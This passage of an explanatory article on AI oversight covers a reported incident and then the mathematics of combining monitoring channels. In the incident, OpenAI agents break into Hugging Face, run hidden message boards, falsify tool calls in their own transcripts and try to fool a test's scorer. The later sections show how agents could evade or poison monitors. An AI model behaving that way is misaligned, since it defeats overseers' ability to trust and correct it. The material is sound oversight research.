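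Once they knew what to look for, independent researchers found several more sites within days. Fortune (2026) describes these sites as the work of agents seemingly built by OpenAI. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers were still finding new ones on 10 September. This kind of search works only for agents that write on public pages in a recognisable way, so it could not have found the message board on Artifactory, which was inside OpenAI's network.

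### Investigating the causes

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. Propensities are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Four companies supplied non-public information for the report, so it depended partly on what they chose to share.

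An investigation would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in the model's training and ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. METR asks for several kinds of access:

- complete transcripts or environments, to reconstruct the events;
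- interviews with staff;
- the models themselves, to see whether they behave the same way in similar situations;
- automated searches of the training data, to find out how often similar incidents occurred in training.

For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Training data matter because a transcript of the attack can't show where the agents' habits came from. OpenAI reviewed its own training runs and found cases in which models earned rewards after breaking into parts of their environment to complete a task. In one run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. If this is right, OpenAI accidentally trained the behaviour into the model. So far, OpenAI's own account is the only public evidence for these findings.

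OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms of their investigation on 29 July. It covered seven questions, six of which resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report, although Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

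The investigation's agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the sighting in May or the discovery on 19 and 20 July. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates, but the investigation's questions did not cover the staff's decision to let the evaluation continue.

In the New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said commercial secrets do not justify limited access, because inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft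 systems whose makers also have secrets to protect.

The time limit may have mattered as much as the scope. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Its three investigators had six days on site. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said that their view changed in big ways during that time, and that they learned important things about how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. With more time, they would probably have made further discoveries.

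The German wiki shows what the investigation missed by excluding wider patterns. It became public nine days after the METR and Redwood report, and OpenAI's spokesperson said it would not have belonged in a report about Hugging Face. That may be a fair way to define one incident, but an investigation confined to one incident can't show that similar things keep happening. The investigators did get a hint of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues record in a footnote that several researchers told them in interviews that these models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

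OpenAI says in its defence that it invited the investigators, supported publication and set a precedent for the industry. It also asked them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. Even with limited access, the investigators corrected the public account. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The transcripts and messages showed that, within hours of setting up their board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, and that they were mostly trying to learn how to fool the scorer.

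An investigator who depends on a developer's invitation has to consider that a critical report may jeopardise the next one. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't tell which passages would have been harsher. A legal duty to admit investigators would ease the problem, because a developer could not respond to a critical report by refusing the next investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that after the wiki was discovered, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether it proved the need for mandatory requirements.

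## How findings from several channels add up

The hostname in Hugging Face's records nearly settled the question on its own. Most findings are much weaker, so an overseer has to combine several of them. If the channels are conditionally independent, the overseer can do this just by multiplying the findings' likelihood ratios.

### The odds formula

Let M be misconduct in a run, and let A and B be the findings of two channels. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of misconduct after both findings:

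P(M | A, B) / P(not M | A, B) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(A, B | M) / P(A, B | not M)]

Under conditional independence, P(A, B | M) equals P(A | M) × P(B | M), and likewise for "not M", so the last fraction splits into one likelihood ratio for each channel:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of A × likelihood ratio of B

Each further independent channel adds one more factor to the formula. With a single finding, the formula is the one used for the home test. Alan Turing, who used this formula in his wartime codebreaking, called it the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015 edition).

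In an invented example from AI oversight, one run in 1,000 contains misconduct, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. Channel A monitors transcripts, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Channel B monitors network traffic, with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 40 for an alarm from A and 70 for an alarm from B.

If A sounds and nobody has looked at B yet, the odds of misconduct are 40 to 999, a probability of 3.85%. If B turns out to have sounded too, the odds become 2,800 to 999 and the probability rises to 74%, though neither alarm alone would justify much confidence.

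An easy mistake is to combine the channels' percentages instead of their likelihood ratios. B's alarm alone gives 6.5%, and averaging that with 3.85% gives about 5%, far below 74%. Each percentage already includes the low base rate, which should count only once.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio of A) + log(likelihood ratio of B)

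In base 10, the log odds in the example start at −3.00. A's alarm adds 1.60 and B's adds 1.85, which brings the total to 0.45, or odds of 2.8 to 1. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1 adds zero. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) suggest using this kind of logarithm to judge how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its denial.

The formula also shows that the false-alarm rate is the error rate to work on when misconduct is rare, because the strength of an alarm depends mostly on it. Even if A caught every case, its alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 50, and the probability of misconduct after an alarm would rise from 3.85% to 4.8%. Halving A's false-alarm rate instead would raise that probability to 7.4%.

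### Acting on either alarm or on both

In a million runs, the example produces these results:

| Alarms | Runs with misconduct | Harmless runs | Chance of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 560 | 200 | 74% |
| Only B | 140 | 9,790 | 1.4% |
| Only A | 240 | 19,780 | 1.2% |
| Neither | 60 | 969,230 | 0.006% |

An overseer who acts on either alarm catches 940 of the 1,000 cases (94%), with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. That rate means false alarms on almost 30,000 harmless runs, or 32 for each real case caught. An overseer who acts only when both alarms sound catches 56% of the cases, with a false-alarm rate of 0.02%.

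The better rule depends on the ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a false alarm. Acting on a run is worthwhile if this ratio, multiplied by the odds of misconduct, is more than 1. For a run that only A flagged, the odds are about 1 to 82, so acting on either alarm makes sense if a miss does more than 82 times as much harm as a false alarm. Below a ratio of about 70, it is better to act only when both alarms sound. Between 70 and 82, the best rule is to act on all of B's alarms and ignore A when it sounds alone.

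Suppose having someone read a flagged run costs $20 and suspending an agent that is doing useful work costs $50,000. Reading a run that only A flagged is worthwhile if it could prevent a loss of about $1,650. Suspending the agent on the same evidence is worthwhile only if it could prevent a loss of over $4 million, but if both channels flagged the run, about $18,000 is enough. A developer can therefore have someone read any run that either channel flags, but suspend the agent only when both flag it.

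Radpour favours catching more hazards, reasoning that a missed hazard can be a catastrophe while a false alarm is a nuisance. That is often true of a single case, but the choice also depends on how many false alarms come with each catastrophe averted. Radpour's projections combine a tired person who spots 50% of hazards with an assistant that spots 70% to get 85%, but they don't include false-alarm rates.

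The either-alarm rule catches 94% of cases because both channels miss only 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same arithmetic in safety cases and call it the product of doubts. In their example, testing makes engineers 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and analysing the code without running it makes them 90% confident. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence.

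They then multiply the combined confidence by the engineers' confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. This is reasonable as a cautious floor but too low as a best estimate, because it assumes zero confidence if the methods are not independent. If testing would still support 95% confidence in that case, the overall figure is about 99%.

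Multiplying the doubts works only when both findings support the same claim. A safety case may instead need two different claims to be true, such as that a monitor will detect an escape and that staff will respond in time. If confidence is 95% in the first claim and 90% in the second, and the two are independent, confidence that both hold is about 86%. Adding a second finding to an argument can therefore raise or lower overall confidence, depending on whether it supports the same claim or another claim the argument needs.

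### What silence is worth

When channel A raises no flag, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.98, or about 0.20. When B raises none, it is 0.30/0.99, or about 0.30. Together these reduce the odds of misconduct from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 16,000. The hit rates matter most here, since raising A's from 0.80 to 0.90 would halve the number of cases that both channels miss.

Silence from both channels is much more reassuring about one run than about many. If both are silent on each of 10,000 runs, there is still a 46% chance that at least one of those runs contains misconduct. The total of 60 missed cases is known only because the example is invented. A real overseer would have to estimate it, perhaps from how much the channels' catches overlap.

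### When channels disagree

If A sounds and B is silent, the formula gives 1.2%, which is lower than the 3.85% from A's alarm alone but still twelve times the base rate. This figure relies on B's average performance, though, and an overseer looking at a particular disagreement can usually make a better estimate.

Evaluators should first check whether each channel could have detected the event. Suppose A flags a transcript in which an agent seems to copy files to an outside server, and B shows no unusual traffic. If the agent ran on a machine whose traffic B doesn't record, B's result is no evidence either way, and the probability returns to 3.85%. If there is an even chance that B covered the machine, the probability is about 2.5%. These figures assume that B's hit rate of 0.70 applies only to traffic it records. If evaluators had included uncovered machines when they measured that rate,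 the calculation would count the same gap in coverage twice.

Coverage also matters when the channels never monitor the same runs. If A monitors 60% of runs and B monitors the other 40%, and misconduct is spread evenly, their combined hit rate is the weighted average of their individual rates of 80% and 70%, which is 76%. When both monitor every run, their combined hit rate is 94%.

Even if both channels covered the event, one of them could have been deceived. An agent may be able to write to the record that one channel reads but not to the record that the other reads, as when agents in the Hugging Face case falsified tool calls in their own transcripts. If half of misbehaving agents could hide their traffic from B, its hit rate would fall to 0.35, and an alarm from A with none from B would again leave about a 2.6% probability of misbehavior. Deception can also cause false alarms. If somebody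 planted suspicious text in harmless runs and raised A's false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%, the likelihood ratio of its alarm would fall from 40 to 8.

Checking coverage first saves work, because deception can't explain why a channel missed an event it didn't cover. An engineer can often determine coverage from the monitor's configuration, whereas assessing deception requires judging what the agent could do and would want to do. Some disagreements arise because the findings measure different things, as with OpenAI's and METR's figures for unmonitored traffic.

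### Dempster-Shafer combination

The odds formula requires two error rates for each channel and a base rate, and overseers rarely have good figures for any of them. Dempster-Shafer theory lets a source leave some of its support uncommitted. Each source distributes a total weight of 1, called mass, over sets of possibilities. It can assign mass to "misconduct", to "no misconduct", or to "either", and the mass on "either" expresses ignorance.

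Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, give it in this form:

m(X) = [sum of m₁(Y) × m₂(Z) over pairs whose overlap is exactly X] / (1 − K)

K is the sum of the products for pairs that can't both be true, so it measures the conflict between the sources. The rule discards those products and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

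Suppose a review of the transcript assigns 0.6 to misconduct and 0.4 to "either", while a review of the network traffic assigns 0.5 to no misconduct and 0.5 to "either". The conflict K is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. After rescaling, misconduct has 0.43, no misconduct has 0.29 and "either" has 0.29. The belief in misconduct is 0.43, and its plausibility is 0.71, which includes the mass on "either". The gap between the two is how much the evidence leaves open. A channel that didn't cover the event puts all its mass on "either", which leaves the other source's result unchanged.

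The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection in 1979. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for these calculations, gives a version in which one doctor thinks a patient has a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour, while a second thinks there is a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow. The rule discards the conflicting 99.99% of the combined mass and scales the remaining 0.01% up to 100%, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory, points out that the result is the same however small a chance the doctors give the tumour, as long as it isn't zero.

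In a 2005 reply described in the same guide, Haenni argued that the fault lies in how the example models the doctors. This seems mostly right. Each doctor gives the other's favourite diagnosis no chance, and ordinary Bayesian multiplication of these numbers, starting from equal odds, also makes the tumour certain. If each doctor instead gives 98% to the favourite and 1% to each of the others, the probability of a tumour falls to about 0.5%, with the rest split evenly between meningitis and concussion. The lesson for overseers is to avoid giving an explanation zero probability unless the evidence rules it out. Otherwise, if one investigator is sure that an incident was a bug and another is sure it was sabotage, combining their judgements could put the blame on an intruder, an explanation both thought unlikely.

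One alternative rule, by Yager, moves the conflicting mass to "any of the three" and so treats the conflict as ignorance. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, would combine sources only if a single table of cases could be consistent with both. That would exclude the doctors' case, but also any two sources that give definite but different percentages to the same exclusive possibilities, as fallible monitors routinely do.

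Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter with an electrical circuit. Using a version of the example with 90% and 10%, they represented each doctor by a set of currents through three lamps. With both sets switched on, meningitis and concussion each got about 45% of the current and the tumour got 10%, which matches simple averaging. But currents add in a circuit connected this way, so the result followed from the choice of apparatus. Two coloured filters placed one behind the other would instead multiply the fractions of light they let through, and only the colour that passed both would emerge, which matches Dempster's rule. Averaging is also a poor rule for the two monitors, since it would turn their agreement into 5%.

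A bigger drawback for AI oversight is the handling of the base rate. Dezert and colleagues argue that Dempster's rule and Bayes' theorem give different results when the prior is informative, as a base rate of one case in 1,000 is. An overseer can avoid this discrepancy by entering the base rate once, as a separate source, and giving each channel masses in proportion to its likelihoods. Dempster's rule then gives the same 74% as the odds formula, but it requires all the numbers that the theory was meant to avoid. Bloomfield and Rushby find such methods plausible for weighing evidence but poorly suited to the logical steps of a safety case, and they think the large number of rival rules suggests that the details remain unsettled. Dempster-Shafer combination therefore seems more useful for recording how much a channel leaves unresolved than for deciding whether to act.

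### One good channel or several weak ones

A second channel costs money to run, and its false alarms take up reviewers' time. B alone flags 10,690 runs, of which 700 are real cases, so reviewers read about 15 runs for each case they find. Adding A under the either-alarm rule finds 240 more cases, but reviewers have to read another 20,020 runs, or about 83 for each extra case.

Suppose reviewers have time for exactly 10,690 runs. With B alone, they find all 700 cases that B flags. If the developer adds A and the reviewers pick at random from all the flagged runs, they find only about 327, so adding the second channel makes oversight worse. They can avoid this by first reading the runs that both channels flagged and then those that only B flagged, but they still find only 700 cases, so at this capacity running A uses resources without helping them find more.

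A becomes very valuable when reviewers don't have time to read all of B's alarms. If they can read only 760 runs, they find about 50 cases by sampling B's alarms, but 560 by reading the runs that both channels flagged. If they have time left after reading all of B's alarms, they can read the runs that only A flagged. The argument for B alone therefore holds when reviewers can read about as many runs as B flags, or when nobody uses agreement between the channels to decide what to read first.

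Reviewer fatigue strengthens that argument. If reviewers recognise 95% of the real cases among B's alarms, they find 665. If using both channels triples the number of alarms and makes reviewers so careless that they recognise fewer than about 71% of the real cases, they find fewer than with B alone.

Combining weak channels gives a worse trade-off. If three independent channels each have a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, acting on any alarm catches 875 cases but flags more than 142,000 harmless runs. Requiring two alarms out of three catches 500 cases with about 7,240 false alarms. Under this rule, the share of real cases among the flagged runs is about the same as for B, but B finds 200 more.

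The number of findings can also mislead an overseer who averages them. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an objection by Graydon and Holloway, who consider an argument with one part at 95% confidence and another at 50%, for an average of 72.5%. Splitting the first part into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that each smaller part should deserve less confidence than the whole. Their reply holds if assessors adjust the figures, but a developer who wants a high score has a reason not to adjust them.

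A developer could instead spend the money for A and B on one better channel. With a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.005, that channel would flag 5,895 runs and catch 900 cases, while the pair would flag 30,710 runs and catch 940. Each of the 40 additional cases would take about 620 extra readings, so judged by average rates, the single channel is the better choice unless a missed case would be very harmful.

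However, average rates hold only if agents don't adapt. If an agent learns to evade B, the better channel, B's catch falls from 900 to zero. A still catches 800, provided the same trick doesn't work on A.

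## Errors that channels share

If an agent can evade two channels with the same trick, running both gives no protection against that trick. The calculations for channels A and B assumed conditional independence, but channels often share records, software, training data or staff.

### What the individual rates leave open

Channel A misses 20% of cases and channel B misses 30%. Both miss 6% if their misses are independent, but the individual rates don't guarantee this. The two channels can't both miss more cases than A misses alone, so the joint miss rate could be as high as 20%. It could also be zero, because misses of 20% and 30% need not overlap. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. For miss rates a and b, they are:

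max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b)

At the upper bound, B catches nothing that A misses. At the lower bound, the pair catches everything.

Suppose 10% of cases happen on machines that neither channel covers, while the overall miss rates stay at 20% and 30%. A's other misses then amount to 10 points spread over the remaining 90% of cases, a rate of 11.1%. For B the rate is 22.2%. If these remaining misses are independent, the result is:

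P(both miss) = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111 × 0.222 = 0.122

Out of 1,000 cases, 122 are now missed by both channels, about twice the 60 that independence predicts. B catches only 78 of the 200 cases that A misses, instead of 140. When neither channel flags anything, the odds of misconduct are about 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 16,000.

Testing each channel separately would not reveal the problem, because neither miss rate has changed. The channels would even seem to confirm each other more often, since both now flag 622 real cases instead of 560.

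Shared false alarms do more damage. If A and B are independent, both raise a false alarm on only 0.02% of harmless runs. Suppose one harmless run in 1,000 is a legitimate backup that looks like data theft in both the transcript and the network traffic. If each channel's false-alarm rate stays the same, the joint rate rises to about 0.12%, and the probability of misconduct after two alarms falls from 74% to 32%. If one harmless run in 200 is such a backup, that probability falls to 10%, not much more than the 6.5% for B's alarm alone. Even a rare shared cause matters because independent channels would seldom raise a false alarm together.

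In the extreme case, A flags every harmless run that B flags, but only 80% of the runs with misconduct that B flags. If B has flagged a run, an alarm from A would therefore lower the probability of misconduct from 6.5% to 5.3%.

### Programs and models that fail together

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system accepts the majority answer. With three versions, the majority is right as long as no two fail together. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers write 27 versions independently. Each version then went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who writes about embedded software.

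Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that each version was extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, at the 99% confidence level, for the problem they had set.

Programmers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if some inputs are harder than others. The same applies to monitors. Suppose two monitors each miss 12% of easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, and 92% of hard cases. Each misses 20% overall. Even if they err independently within each group, both miss 0.90 × 0.12² + 0.10 × 0.92² = 9.8% of all cases, compared with 4% if every case were equally hard. In general, for two monitors that find the same cases hard:

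P(both miss) = (average miss probability)² + variance of the miss probability across cases

For two different channels, the covariance of their miss probabilities replaces the variance. The covariance can be negative if the cases that are hard for one channel are easy for the other, as with the early and late coronavirus tests. An overseer choosing a second channel should therefore look for one that works well on the first channel's hard cases.

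Extra versions still help despite Knight and Leveson's result, since missing 9.8% of cases is better than missing 20%. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how language models have revived interest in the method by making programs cheap to write. However, versions written by language models may share more errors than versions written by 27 people.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the mistakes of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, while random choice would produce 12.7%. On the second leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with shared characteristics agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. A developer who picks the two most accurate models as monitors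 may therefore get a pair with unusually similar errors.

Two models can also give the same wrong answer because it is an especially common mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. It counts only agreement above that rate as evidence that a particular pair has something in common.

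*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which barely changed after excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. If r is the correlation and the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts is worth as much as averaging 3/(1 + 2r) independent ones, or about 1.2 for these models. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between people's errors. At 0.2, three people's forecasts would be worth about 2.1 independent ones.

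Some of the high correlation comes from chance in the events rather than from shared faults. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction, and two forecasters who gave every event its true probability would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with people also depends on whether the figures for people come from questions whose outcomes depend as much on chance.

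*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random errors from shared ones in models' rough estimates of quantities. A model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around its average answer, so averaging them removes this variation. But different models' average errors on the same questions had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67, by measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. Averaging across models therefore did little to remove the shared error, and no mixed team significantly outperformed the best single-model team.

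Mistakes in the answer key could make models appear to share errors, because every model that answered those questions correctly would be marked wrong. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible cases, too few to explain the result. Models from the same family also weren't detectably more alike than models from different families. This finding differs from the leaderboard study's and may not hold for larger models, but it suggests that buying the second monitor from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

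Zanolini (2026) similarly argues in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that when monitors that approve an agent's actions share an input or base model, they may fail together, and that overseers should count independent sources instead of votes.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Philosophers of science study a related claim, the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than repeated evidence of one kind. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) describes exceptions in which positive results from one instrument confirm a hypothesis more than the same results from several independent instruments.

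Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, gives a simple version of their model. An instrument is reliable with probability ρ, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. The likelihood ratio of two positive reports is then:

one instrument used twice: 1 + ρ / ((1 − ρ)a²)

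two independent instruments: (1 + ρ / ((1 − ρ)a))²

Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable (ρ = 0.2), and an unreliable one gives a positive report at random 10% of the time (a = 0.1). Two positive reports then have a likelihood ratio of 26 if they come from one instrument and 12.25 if they come from two. They raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at 10% to 74% in the first case and 58% in the second. A randomiser would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so two from the same instrument suggest that it is reliable, and the probability that it is rises from 20% to 71%. With two instruments, each has given only one positive report, and the probability that it is reliable rises only to 41%. In this version of the model, one instrument can provide stronger support than two only if each instrument is more likely to be unreliable than reliable.

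Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objects to modelling an unreliable source as a randomiser and models it as systematically biased instead. A biased source gives the same report every time, so asking it again adds nothing. With the same numbers, two positive reports from one source have a likelihood ratio of only 3.5, while positive reports from two independent sources still have a ratio of 12.25. Two fully independent sources always confirm more than one in this model. The model seems closer to AI oversight, where a faulty reader usually has a persistent bias, like the AI readers that adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing.

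In Claveau's model, making partly independent sources somewhat more independent can also reduce confirmation, but only if they are at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes replies that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent, and proposes a simpler one that removes these exceptions but not those found by Hartmann and Bovens.

In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider both earlier models too extreme. In their model, a reliable study sometimes errs, and a biased one, perhaps sponsored by a drug's manufacturer, is more likely to report success, but its results still depend on the truth. They find that repeating a study with the same team can still confirm a hypothesis more than using an independent team. This happens when a biased study's positive report has a higher likelihood ratio than a reliable study's.

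Suppose a reliable study reports success for 50% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, while a biased one reports success for 90% and 6% (all figures are invented). A positive report has a likelihood ratio of 10 from the reliable study and 15 from the biased one, so the biased study is the better detector. If each team is equally likely to run either kind of study, and always runs the same kind, two positive reports from one team have a combined likelihood ratio of 174, slightly more than the 162 from two independent teams. If the biased study instead reported success for 30% of the drugs that don't work, the ratios would be 11 for one team and 16 for independent teams.

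Evidence can also vary in what it tests. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, model a hypothesis with several observable consequences. One of their examples can be applied to an AI model with a 50% chance of having a hidden objective. Suppose a particular sign appears in a third of models with such an objective and in 1% of models without one. The evaluator has a 75% chance of being reliable and about an 8% chance of being biased towards finding signs. If the evaluator reports the sign, the probability of a hidden objective rises from 50% to 79%. A second report of the same sign leaves it at 79%. But if the same evaluator also reports a different, equally rare sign, the probability falls to 67%.

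The probability that the model has a hidden objective falls when the same evaluator reports a second sign. Even a model with a hidden objective would show both signs only about 11% of the time, so a biased evaluator becomes a more likely explanation. If an independent evaluator had reported the second sign, that probability would be about 93% under the same formulas. Overseers who add a new test therefore benefit from having someone else run it with different tools. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence gives stronger support, is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

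All these exceptions arise because a report changes the overseer's estimate of how reliable the channel is, as well as how likely the hypothesis is. Measuring a channel's error rates in advance makes these exceptions less important.

### Safety arguments with two legs

A safety case can support one claim with two separate arguments, which engineers call legs. The safety case for the software that protects the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power plant did this. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much confidence a second leg adds. Each leg relies on evidence, such as thousands of tests without a failure, and on assumptions, such as that the tests resemble real use.

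Let α be the doubt that remains about the claim if a leg's assumptions hold, and p the probability that they don't. If the claim counts as false whenever the assumptions are false, the doubt is at most:

α(1 − p) + p

When α and p are both 10%, the doubt is 19%, so confidence is 81%. More tests of the same kind can reduce α but not p, so they can't raise confidence above 90%.

For two similar legs, Bloomfield and Littlewood replace p with r, the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. They cautiously assume that two sound legs together leave as much doubt as one. If the assumptions fail independently, r is 1% and confidence rises to 89.1%. If r is 5%, confidence reaches only 85.5%. If the two sets always fail together, r is 10% and confidence stays at 81%. Two very different legs can give higher confidence. A similar calculation gives 98.1% for tests at 81% confidence combined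 with a mathematical proof at 90%, if their assumptions are independent.

Assumptions about a system are probably not independent, because finding one wrong suggests that the engineers misunderstand the system more generally. A study of physical constants such as the speed of light found that physicists around the world, working in separate groups, were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements for more than a century.

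*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) builds a fuller model with one leg based on testing and one on proof. The tests need an oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, and the proof needs a correct specification. A mistake in the specification makes a mistake in the oracle more likely. In one example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and both together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts, as if the legs were independent, would give 1.4%.

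In another example, adding the second leg lowers confidence in the claim. After 10,006 tests without a failure, confidence is 99.96%. A successful proof then reduces it to 96.7%, even though the same proof without the tests would have raised confidence from 80% to 96.6%. In this model, an imperfect program almost never passes a proof against a correct specification, but any program passes against an incorrect one. Passing therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%, and a wrong specification makes a faulty program more likely.

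Tests without failures can also be evidence that the oracle is wrong. In a third example, 17,921 failure-free tests reduce confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 67%, because the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright deliberately searched for these reversals, and concede that some of the numbers may not match any real expert's beliefs. The examples still apply to AI testing, where a model may pass every test because it is safe or because the grader misses its failures.

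### When everyone agrees

Gunn and colleagues found that unanimity can signal a fault. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* makes a related point about AI agents that check one another's work. If they all fail in the same way, a person watching may take their agreement as evidence that the system is working.

Too much agreement among monitors can weaken the evidence of misconduct. Suppose each of several monitors flags 80% of runs with misconduct and 5% of harmless runs, and 10% of runs contain misconduct. There is also a 1% chance of a fault, such as a corrupted data feed, that sets off every monitor whatever the run contains. The monitors are otherwise independent.

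| Number of monitors, all sounding | Chance of misconduct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 19% |

Alarms from all ten monitors are weaker evidence of misconduct than one alarm from a single monitor. Without a fault, real misconduct would set off all ten only 11% of the time, so a shared fault becomes a serious alternative explanation. If nine monitors sounded and one stayed silent, misconduct would be almost certain, because the fault would have set off all ten.

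The effect depends on how good the monitors are. If each caught 99% of real cases, all ten would usually flag a real case, and ten alarms would still leave a 91% chance of misconduct. Unanimous alarms therefore justify checking the data feed but not dismissing the case. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign.

### Layers of protection

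The same arithmetic applies to preventing misconduct. Developers who rely on defence in depth use several protections, so that if one fails, another may work. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. They find the most overlap among three techniques that fit easily into current training:

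- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model does the rating;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

Five conditions threaten all three. One is that a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, and another is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A developer that used all three would have much less protection than one would expect from the number.

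Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Dung and Mai think this could expose a model that fakes good behaviour, though the two debaters might collude. Representation engineering, which alters a model's activations directly, has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. But both are vulnerable if the model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways. So are all the other techniques except Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals.

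The paper describes its analysis as exploratory. The analysis records whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how often that would happen, so it gives no joint failure rate. It also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which the paper describes as promising additions because they work so differently from training.

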